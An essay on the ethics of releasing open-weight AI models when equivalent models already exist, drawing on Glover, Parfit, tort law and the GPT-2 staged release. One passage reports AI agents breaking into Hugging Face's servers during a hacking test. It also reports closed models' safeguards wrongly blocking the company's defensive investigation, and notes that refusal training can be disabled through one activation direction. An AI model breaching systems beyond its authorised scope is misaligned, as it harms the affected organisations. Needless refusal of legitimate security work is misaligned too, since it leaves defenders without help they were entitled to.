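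Glover first considers acts that make only a tiny difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty about doing it again, but then notice that each of the 100 bowls holds 100 beans and that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers lose as much food as before, but Glover writes that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

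Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If 100 such acts together cause one noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. Each bandit takes a hundredth of 100 lunches, or one lunch in total. By this principle, a developer can't dismiss a step of the ratchet just because it is small.

The principle doesn't apply to a release that adds nothing. Glover compares such acts to votes in an election, where a candidate either wins or loses, so an extra vote for someone who already has enough to win doesn't change the result. Deliberate misuse can work the same way, because a criminal who already has a suitable model gains nothing from an identical one.

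A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, answers that it depends on how we describe the act. The result could be terrible if every developer published its dangerous models, but nothing would change if every developer published only models that matched one already available. Once the description includes all the relevant facts, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one developer's release.

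Glover therefore thinks that only side effects can count against an act that makes no difference to the main outcome. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, his refusal might influence colleagues, and years of work he disapproves of might damage his honesty or self-respect. Glover admits that these reasons may not be enough if the scientist has a large family to support, no other job offers and no influence on his profession.

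Glover also discusses the view, which he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me. A developer could say the same about dangerous weights. Glover objects that when people refuse to take part in a wrong, others often suffer for it. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, when soldiers will otherwise shoot all 20. If a developer withholds weights, honest users would bear the loss. But they lose little if they already have an equally good model, so Glover's objection to withholding is weaker here than in the case of the captives.

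Fairness might be another reason to withhold the weights. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting when one's party is certain to win. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. If a rival withholds its own model and loses customers to the developer that publishes, it might complain on either ground.

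### Parfit's two shooters

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his main example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. The victim would still have died if either one hadn't fired, so if only the difference each person makes can count, neither did anything wrong. Parfit considers this absurd.

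Parfit defines the group as the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. X and Y form such a group. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but including Astaire is unnecessary, so he isn't responsible.

Suppose that developer A publishes a model in March, developer B publishes an equally capable one in June, and a criminal uses one of them in an attack in September. If only one developer had withheld its model, the criminal would have used the other model. The attack would have failed only if both had withheld their models, so A and B belong to the group that made it possible.

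This changes if B would not have published without A. Parfit describes a case in which X tricks someone into drinking a deadly poison. Y then saves another person's life in a way that unavoidably kills the victim quickly and painlessly, and does so only because the victim is about to die anyway. Without the poison, Y wouldn't have acted and the victim would have lived. X alone is therefore responsible, and Parfit thinks Y did the right thing.

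A developer with a firm policy of never exceeding what is already public could use the same defence, and whoever published first would be responsible. The defence would fail for a developer that would have published anyway. Outsiders would find this hard to check because it depends on what the developer would have done if no comparable model had been public. Y also had a very good reason to act, and a developer that only wants to attract customers has a weaker one.

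Parfit also considers harms spread too thinly to notice. In his example, each of 1,000 torturers used to turn the switch on one victim's machine 1,000 times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. Every victim still suffers 1,000 turns, but no single torturer makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as before. Similarly, suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of being defrauded by one in a million for each of 100 million people. Nobody would notice the change in their own risk, but there would be 100 more victims a year. Under both Glover's principle and Parfit's, this counts against the release, since it changes the outcome.

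### Parfit's change of mind and Petersson's reply

Parfit later withdrew the claim about groups in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He held that, judged by all the facts, the two shooters together acted wrongly but neither did so individually. Each may still deserve blame. If neither knew about the other, each may be blamed because each was trying to kill. If both knew, blame depends on factors such as their motives and whether they had agreed to shoot. A developer who publishes second usually knows about the earlier model, so its case is closer to that of shooters who know about each other.

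In the draft, Parfit also considers whether it matters if the rest of the harm comes from other people or from nature. A torturer's nephew is about to press the button on machines that are already half-primed when his uncle tells him that lightning primed them and that no other torturers are at work. Parfit thinks the nephew would act just as wrongly either way, because the effect on the victims is the same. By this reasoning, it shouldn't matter morally whether the help a misuser could already get comes from a textbook or from another company's model. California's SB 53, however, treats the two differently.

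Eggleston (2003) argued in *Does Participation Matter?* that Parfit was inconsistent about whether taking part matters when it makes no difference. In Parfit's example, four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, and he held that a fifth person should save ten people elsewhere because joining the four would add nothing. If joining a rescue that is already certain to succeed has no value, it is hard to see why joining a harm that is already certain to happen should be wrong.

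Petersson (2004) argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that an act can help to cause a harm without increasing it. If Y shoots a man who would have died of poison a few minutes later, the bullet still causes his death. We can therefore condemn each shooter for what the shot tends to cause, without saying that membership of a group is wrong in itself. Petersson doesn't claim that this proves the shooters acted wrongly, only that people who think they did need not rely on mere participation.

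If a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers using B's model, B's weights help cause the break-in even though A's would have worked just as well. A model that no criminal would ever choose plays no part in causing break-ins, so its developer would not be responsible for them just because it had published something similar.

### Why courts relax the "but for" test

To decide whether someone caused an injury, courts usually ask whether it would have happened but for that person's conduct. This test fails when several people each do enough to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. The test's result depends on how many of the mines failed to protect the worker.

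| Mines without protection | Does the worker fall ill? | Would protection at one of these mines have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No illness to prevent |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 4 or 5 | Yes | No |

Under a strict "but for" test, two careless companies would both be liable, but none of five would be, because each of the five could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable.

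In Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial element in causing the damage, even if the other fire alone would have destroyed the property. Otherwise, a victim could lose the right to compensation because there had been more than one fire.

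Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to harming one person, for example by producing non-consensual intimate images. They also think a company is more exposed to liability if it recognises a risk and adds safeguards, then weakens them because a competitor has weakened its own. Having acknowledged the risk, the company can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer that withholds a model because of its hacking capabilities, then publishes it after a rival releases a similar one, could face this problem.

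They present this as a possible risk, without a full legal analysis, and cite no ruling on model weights. Relaxing the "but for" test settles only one part of a claim. A victim would usually still have to show that the developer was careless, and a criminal's deliberate decision also comes between the release and the harm. The asbestos analogy fits someone harmed by images from several models better than the victim of a single attack, because the worker breathed in dust at every mine, whereas a hacker may have used only one of two available models.

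### The second model and the twentieth

Suppose that only differences in outcome count. A developer whose model is the second of two equivalent ones then has no reason to withhold it, and even a small benefit is enough to justify publishing. But it can rarely be certain that the models are equivalent, and Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that its model adds nothing, but sees a 1% chance that it raises the yearly probability of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000. The expected harm is

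0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1 death a year

The developer has to weigh the chance of adding something dangerous against the benefits to honest users. Both are probably smaller for a twentieth model, because the 19 earlier models would all have to lack whatever it adds.

Developers can also have a reason based on outcomes to withhold if none of them has published yet, even when the harm will happen if any one of them publishes. Parfit argues in a 1988 draft that if nobody can prevent a harm alone, each person should still do their part when they lose nothing by it and there is any chance that enough others will do theirs. If they would lose something, they should weigh that loss against that chance.

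| Chance that each other developer withholds | Expected harm avoided by withholding, 2 developers | Expected harm avoided by withholding, 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.0002 |
| 90% | 90 | 13.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 82.6 |

If a developer loses one unit by withholding, then with two developers, withholding is worthwhile for either of them in every row. With 20 developers, it is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least about 78% likely to withhold. After one developer has published an equivalent model, withholding avoids nothing.

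If joining a group that together causes harm is wrong in itself, the second developer has a reason to withhold the weights, even though doing so protects nobody. An important benefit that existing models don't provide could outweigh that reason.

The twentieth developer has the same reason to withhold its weights as the first, and that reason may be just as strong. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit rejects dividing the credit for a rescue equally among the rescuers, and he doesn't think a torturer does less wrong because there are 999 others. Many people will find this hard to accept for a twentieth model. They could cite Parfit's example of people pouring water into a cart for wounded men, where nobody has a reason to add more once the cart is full because the extra water would only spill, and argue that extra harm is blameless in the same way. But Parfit applies this rule only to benefits.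 Applied to harms, it would excuse two shooters who each knew that the other was about to fire.

The twentieth developer can more plausibly defend itself by showing that it would not have published if the earlier models hadn't been available, or, on Petersson's account, that its model has no tendency to cause harm.

The two views give different answers only if the release changes nothing. If the new model is slightly more capable or reaches more misusers, the extra harm is a reason against release on both views. On Parfit's later position, 20 developers can also act wrongly together, by causing a harm they could have avoided without an unreasonable sacrifice, even if none of them acted wrongly alone. This supports a rule that binds all 20, but it doesn't give the twentieth a reason to withhold its model once the others have published.

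## Withholding as precedent and as signal

If people can already download an equivalent model, withholding a new one prevents no attacks, but it may influence what other developers do with their next models. Glover counted such effects among the few reasons his scientist still had to refuse the work. The no-added-risk argument assumes these effects don't exist.

A decision is a precedent if it makes similar decisions easier to expect or defend. It is a signal if other people can learn from it what the developer knows or is committed to. Suppose a company withholds a model that gives good advice on growing viruses. An employee of another company can cite this precedent to argue for delaying a similar model. A biosecurity official might take the decision as a signal that the model did alarmingly well in private tests.

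Neither has any effect unless other developers:

1. see the decision
2. learn the reasons for it
3. believe those reasons
4. are willing to respond, even if this costs them users or prestige

Withholding a model's weights signals danger to rivals only if they believe the developer's stated reasons. It can set a precedent even if some rivals doubt those reasons, because a developer may follow a practice it considers pointless in order to avoid criticism. Rivals are harder to convince when a comparable open model is already public. Withholding the new model then clearly protects nobody directly, so the developer has to explain that it is thinking of later, more dangerous models.

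### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to set a precedent for withholding weights in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In February it published the smallest of four versions and withheld the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account, gives fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media as the main concerns. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to a "staged release", in which it would publish progressively larger versions.

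| 2019 | What OpenAI published | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI researchers present Grover, a similar model, and hold back its larger versions |
| June | | Connor Leahy says he will publish a copy of the largest GPT-2, then decides not to |
| August | 774 million parameters | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen publish their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
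| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Grover team publishes its largest version |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

The direct danger was only part of OpenAI's motive. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". The employee expected AI to improve quickly and wanted to change publication norms while doing so still seemed like a joke, so that the field would be ready when it mattered. OpenAI's staff had also read a January 2019 post in which Google researchers mentioned generating long, realistic articles. The staff expected Google to publish without special precautions and wanted to shape the debate first.

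Staged release makes sense only for a model that is ahead of what is public. A developer therefore has to find capabilities that are both risky and not already widely available, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate for staged release because its text was clearly better than that of earlier models. Even so, one critic mocked the idea that a small gain on a standard test had suddenly made a model dangerous. Withholding GPT-2 to prevent its use in tasks such as automated surveillance would have achieved little, because GPT-2 was hardly better than public models at sorting and searching text.

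OpenAI used the nine months for research and gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest version. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that it could produce propaganda for each.

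### The copy that Gokaslan and Cohen published

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a model the size of the largest GPT-2, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their replication on 22 August. According to Shevlane, the replication's test results were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest.

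In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues give several reasons for releasing their model. They wanted others to be able to build on it. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, but two students with no experience of language modelling had managed it with about $50,000 of computing, so large numbers of people could do the same. They also thought that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, as the Grover team had found.

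This resembles the no-added-risk argument, but that argument normally starts from a comparable model that people can already download. Gokaslan and Cohen could point only to one that others could build, and their own release made a comparable model public. A spammer with no technical skill could not have trained a copy of GPT-2, but could perhaps have used theirs.

Within weeks, other developers cited such models as a precedent for publishing their own. When the Grover team published its largest version in September, it wrote that it saw "little harm" in a full release because several other large language models were now public. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the number of models like GPT-2 had contributed to OpenAI's own decision to publish.

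Commercial interests also worked against OpenAI's plan. Google gave the students free computing time. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its own chips, which were for a while the easiest way to train models of this kind. The head of the Google programme asked the students to publish quietly, because an earlier project had attracted too much attention.

### Connor Leahy's change of mind

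Leahy did that earlier project as an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish his copy unless somebody convinced him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using Google computing time he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that the secrecy had also made the project more attractive because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

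Leahy emailed OpenAI and spoke the next day to Jack Clark, then its head of policy, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russian disinformation campaigns. Leahy took the risks more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, then changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Shlegeris said that publishing the copy would probably not do much direct harm. He thought it mattered more that researchers could delay a release over safety concerns without others mocking or undercutting them, because one day a model would be truly dangerous. Leahy agreed at once, as he didn't want to become known as the first person to break such a norm.

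Leahy's copy then turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* reports scores on three text-prediction tests, where lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The developer thought his model was probably less dangerous at generating text than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He still withheld it because it might have saved somebody computing time in training a better model, and because releasing it "would undermine my overall message either way".

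Leahy's decision to withhold his model was close to a pure case of withholding for the sake of precedent, since it had almost no direct effect. Clark's information about the danger, the kind a signal conveys, had only partly persuaded him. He gave up his plan to release the model when somebody explained what his decision would teach other researchers. But it took at least two private conversations to persuade this one student, who had publicly invited people to change his mind. Gokaslan and Cohen didn't contact OpenAI's policy team about their plans, and the GPT-2 researchers they had asked for technical help never replied.

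### The final release and the evidence of misuse

OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. Larger models were public by then, but OpenAI kept to its staged release plan to give other developers a test case of the full process. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, documentation or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined groups could replicate an unreleased model.

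Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. The people there who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI therefore concluded that unskilled and moderately skilled misusers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It could not observe state-backed groups this way.

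The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that withholding worked. Three smaller versions and at least one comparable copy were public before November, and OpenAI found no misuse of those either. The likelier explanation is that GPT-2 was less useful to misusers than OpenAI had feared in February, at least to those OpenAI could watch.

### What the withholding achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. About four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The delay was real, but the model turned out to cause little visible harm.

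The effect on other developers is easier to see, because several had similar models in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), Crootof calls OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and lists developers it had influenced. The following account draws on her list and Shevlane's interviews.

| Developer | What it did | Evidence of OpenAI's influence |
|---|---|---|
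| Hugging Face | Limited the release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it | OpenAI says the company explicitly adopted a similar approach |
| Grover team | Held back its larger versions for about four months | The lead researcher disagreed with OpenAI about the danger but didn't want to upset colleagues |
| AI21 Labs | Published only a small version | It cited the sizes of GPT-2 and Grover that were already public |
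| NVIDIA | Published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but not the weights | An OpenAI employee thought NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity |
| Connor Leahy | Withheld his copy | He wanted to support a norm of caution |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | Published | They rejected OpenAI's strategy |
| Salesforce | Published | It discussed the ethics at length but argued that scientists' self-regulation was not enough |

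Five of the seven developers listed held back their models at first, and at least two of those seem to have done so without sharing OpenAI's concerns. The precedent therefore had more effect than the signal. We don't know how many of the five would have held back anyway, and the list is skewed towards developers who discussed their decisions with OpenAI or in public.

Five out of seven was also too few to keep models of this kind private, since one published copy was enough. If each of seven developers independently holds back with a probability of 5/7, the chance that all of them do is

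(5/7)⁷ ≈ 9%

Shevlane explains why wider agreement was unlikely. Researchers build their careers on publishing, and universities have little power to stop them. The papers accepted at ICML 2020, a major AI conference, came from nearly 500 organisations. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that biotechnology and computer security have established procedures and institutions for deciding whether to restrict research. AI had few of these in 2019.

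The idea of staged release outlasted GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which offered hosted access to the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 before publishing its weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. A survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found less support for requiring authors to share code, data or trained models than other parts of their work. This suggests many researchers accepted some withholding, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was the reason.

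### Estimating the value of a precedent

A simple model shows how much a precedent might be worth. Suppose that n later developers each have a model that would cause H units of harm if published, and that withholding now raises the chance that each holds back by Δp. The expected harm avoided is

V = n × Δp × H

If withholding raises the chance by 2 percentage points for each of five developers, and each model would cause 10 units of harm, the precedent is worth

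5 × 0.02 × 10 = 1 unit

This holds even if withholding the current model has no direct effect at all. The 2 points can come from the four conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a later developer notices the decision, a 40% chance that a developer who notices also learns the reasons, a 50% chance that it then believes them, and a 20% chance that it is then willing to hold back a model it would otherwise have published. The overall chance is

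0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

Withholding a model has no value as precedent if the developer tells no one it has done so, or if its rivals will publish their models whatever it does.

| Case | Change in each developer's chance of holding back | Developers affected | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five might respond | +2 points | 5 | 1 unit |
| Only two hear about the decision | +2 points | 2 | 0.4 units |
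| Nobody responds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The secrecy provokes replication | −1 point | 5 | −0.5 units |

(All the figures are invented.) The last row is a real possibility, because secrecy was part of what attracted Leahy to the project.

The estimate also assumes that each withheld model prevents a separate 10 units of harm. This is reasonable for accidents or for models with different dangerous skills. But if the five models are equivalent, and any one of them would cause the whole 10 units, withholding prevents that harm only if all five developers do it. The value of withholding then depends on how many developers already do it.

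| Chance that each developer holds back | Chance that all five do, before | Chance that all five do, after | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 22% | 0.03% | 0.05% | about 0.002 units |
| Rises from 90% to 92% | 59% | 66% | about 0.7 units |

The same 2 points are worth several hundred times more in the second row, so a precedent for withholding equivalent models is worth most when nearly everyone is already careful and almost nothing when most developers publish. This matters for a developer in late 2026, when several companies are publishing leading open models within weeks of each other.

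It would also be a mistake to count 10 units for a later model that only matches one already public. The precedent has value only if it carries over to models that would add a lot of harm, as Shlegeris argued. That is uncertain, because withholding a model that adds no risk could accustom developers to caution, or it could convince them that people who raise safety concerns exaggerate.

### Developers' responses in 2025 and 2026

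More recently, some developers have taken other companies' releases into account. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models before publishing it in August 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI also approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models. Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability slightly below that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Meta's chief executive presented open releases as a way to challenge Chinese models. Several company policies explicitly allow weaker safeguards once a rival has released a dangerous model.

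There is less evidence that restraint influences other developers. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and later published its malicious fine-tuning method. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The paper acknowledges that both companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders would have to trust that judgment. OpenAI's decision was highly visible and came with published reasons, so in this case the missing condition for influence was probably other developers' willingness to respond.

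In August 2025, an AI Frontiers commentary arguing for open models at the frontier described an "unspoken consensus" that was forming. Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models in future. OpenAI was publishing only open models that were less capable than its best closed ones. The two companies might have been influencing each other, but their commercial reasons to sell access to their strongest models could explain the pattern equally well. A year later Meta was planning to publish the weights of its most advanced model on the market, so any consensus was fragile.

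Schneier (2026) describes Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3 in stages. Both models are good at finding software flaws, but that similarity doesn't show that Anthropic's decision influenced Z.ai's.

None of these developers is known to have cited another company's restraint as a reason for its own. This is only weak evidence against such influence, because a company can be influenced by a rival's caution without saying so, and the cases here are only a few of the release decisions made in these two years.

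The Moonshot case suggests another way for restraint to spread. If DeepSeek had withheld V4.1 Flash, Moonshot's aim of not extending the public frontier might have led it to cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills further or withhold the model. A developer with that aim responds to what others publish, whether or not it cares about their reasons. But withholding a model has this effect only if its release would have extended the public frontier.

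### Marketing, obscurity and less careful developers

Withholding weights can look like marketing, and some researchers dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains that this is hard to avoid, because the new and powerful capabilities that create risk also earn scientific credit. A developer that calls its model dangerous is therefore also claiming an achievement. The suspicion is stronger when a company sells access to a model whose weights it withholds, since keeping them private protects its revenue.

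Crootof calls this the pretext problem. She suggests that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can weigh the stated risk against the commercial benefit. Her solution suits dangerous models better than models comparable to one already public. If outsiders can see that a model adds almost no risk, its danger is not a believable reason to withhold it, and the developer would have to say openly, as Leahy did, that it is acting for the sake of a norm.

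A decision to withhold a model can also go unnoticed. GPT-2 was new enough that withholding it made the news, and Leahy's plan drew reactions from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy. A company that withholds another model of a familiar kind in late 2026 gives journalists little to write about. It could publicise the decision, but that could also lead people to discuss how to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues think that media coverage prompted much of the early discussion of misusing GPT-2.

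The most serious objection to withholding weights is that it may let careless developers set the norm for open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. If careful developers stop publishing, the open models people use, and the release practices new developers copy, will come from companies that test less. A careful developer might set a better example by publishing its model with thorough tests than by withholding it, although the aftermath of gpt-oss suggests that others may not follow that example either.

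A norm of caution can also be too strong. In a retrospective on GPT-2 quoted by Willison (2024), Clark warns against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, and adds that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. His warning concerns policy rather than voluntary decisions by companies, but it partly applies to Shlegeris's argument that developers should make sacrifices now because of models that nobody has built yet. If those models never become as dangerous as expected, the norm will have delayed useful releases for nothing.

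## What withholding gives up, and partial alternatives

Withholding a model gives up whatever good its release would have done. If a comparable open model is already public, that good may be small for the same reason that the added risk is small. But one can be small without the other, and some options between publishing and withholding keep part of the benefit.

### What a further release offers

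Much safety research needs the weights themselves. Thinking Machines, an American company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, gives an example in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Researchers found that refusal training is shallow, mostly affecting the first few words of a reply, and that anyone can disable it by changing a single direction in the model's internal activity. They could discover this only because they had open weights. Another open model lets researchers check whether such a finding holds elsewhere, though a twentieth adds less than the second did. Releasing a model's weights is also the only way to let outsiders freely check its developer's claims about it.

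Defenders may need an open model at short notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. The company then turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, according to Axios.

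This is good evidence that having one capable open model helps, but weaker evidence that having a second does. GLM-5.2 had been public since June. If Z.ai had withheld it, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on UK AISI's simulated network attack. Nobody has reported how much that would have slowed the investigation.

A further release can also strengthen competition, though a second supplier does more to lower prices than a twentieth. And it can displace the models of less careful developers. Suppose N people use the new model, a share s of them would otherwise have used the older one, r is the older model's yearly rate of accidental harm per user, and the new model's rate is ρ times as high. The release then changes the yearly harm by

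N × r × (ρ − s)

In the earlier example, an equally harmful new model attracted 4 million users, took 3 million of them from the older model, and added one case a year. If the new model were half as harmful, releasing it would prevent one case a year instead.

Drawing users away from a careless developer's model does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals can keep downloading that model. At most it helps with unskilled misusers who take whatever is popular. Nobody seems to have measured how many users a careful release draws away from a careless one. The ATOM Project, which promotes American open models, wrote in November 2025 that there were about as many American as Chinese developers of good open models, but that many of the Americans published smaller models under tighter licences, with "a far more muted impact". If so, a cautious release may draw few users away from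 careless ones.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. The text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

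The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, that competition spreads the gains, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions, but respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

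Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. More importantly, the letter opposes restrictions on open weights as a class, which limits its relevance to one developer's decision. A hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines needs only one good open model, so most of the benefits of open weights would remain if any single developer withheld an equivalent.

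Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company post on 27 July. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on American firms using Chinese ones because it would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

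Amodei agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

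Critics quoted by The Next Web think Anthropic was protecting its business, which open models undercut, but that can't be the whole explanation because Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models and they signed. The tests Amodei proposes could show that a model helps with viruses, but not whether attackers or defenders will use it more. His proposal also doesn't settle what should happen to a model that fails if an equally dangerous one is already public.

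### The symmetry between risk and benefit

The earlier formula for misuse has a counterpart for honest use. Write b_j(c) for the good that honest user j does with a model of capability c, and c_j(S) for the capability of the best model that j can use. The total benefit is

B(S) = Σ b_j(c_j(S))

Releasing a new model adds no benefit if every honest user already has one as good, just as it adds no misuse if every misuser does. A developer who dismisses the risk of release because a comparable model is already public therefore can't count every new download as a benefit. And a developer who says the release matters because more people will adopt the model has granted that it adds something, possibly for misusers as well.

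Thinking Machines comes close to making both claims. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as strong in dangerous domains, and it presents strong open models as a way to put AI development in many hands. It rightly treated the comparison of capabilities as necessary but not sufficient, and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Four outside organisations tested the model, and the company trained versions that comply with harmful requests. It found nothing that meaningfully exceeded existing open models. These are the company's own conclusions.

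The symmetry fails in several situations. The simplest is when a model improves on its rivals at ordinary work but only matches them at dangerous work. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index but not on Moonshot's hacking test. Its release gave honest users something new and, judging by that one test, did not do the same for hackers.

Honest users also face constraints that criminals ignore. If the American government had banned companies from using Chinese open models, an American model that only matched the Chinese ones would have helped those companies a lot. It wouldn't have helped criminals, who would have kept using the Chinese models. Licences, procurement rules and the need for a support contract have a similar effect. The effect is smaller for firms that don't mind where a model comes from, such as Revolut.

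How much this matters depends on numbers nobody has. In the earlier example of reach, the 15 less skilled newcomers added 0.075 successful attacks a year. Suppose the same release also reaches security teams that couldn't use the older model, and each team prevents 0.002 attacks a year.

| Security teams gained | Attacks prevented | Attacks added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.075 | 0.925 fewer |
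| 20 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.035 more |

Misusers can also gain more than defenders from another open model. Established defenders may have access to something better than any open model, for example through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its cyber models to find and fix flaws. Another open model of middling skill adds little for them. Criminals can't join such programmes, so they depend on what they can download. But Hugging Face's experience illustrates that many defenders are outside these programmes too, or discover during an emergency that the safeguards don't recognise them as defenders.

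### Greenblatt's weighing of two kinds of death

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the earlier estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons. He made it in 2025, after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability. He values the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To match that, open weights would have to raise world output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models through an API, and he doubts that their ordinary benefits are that large.

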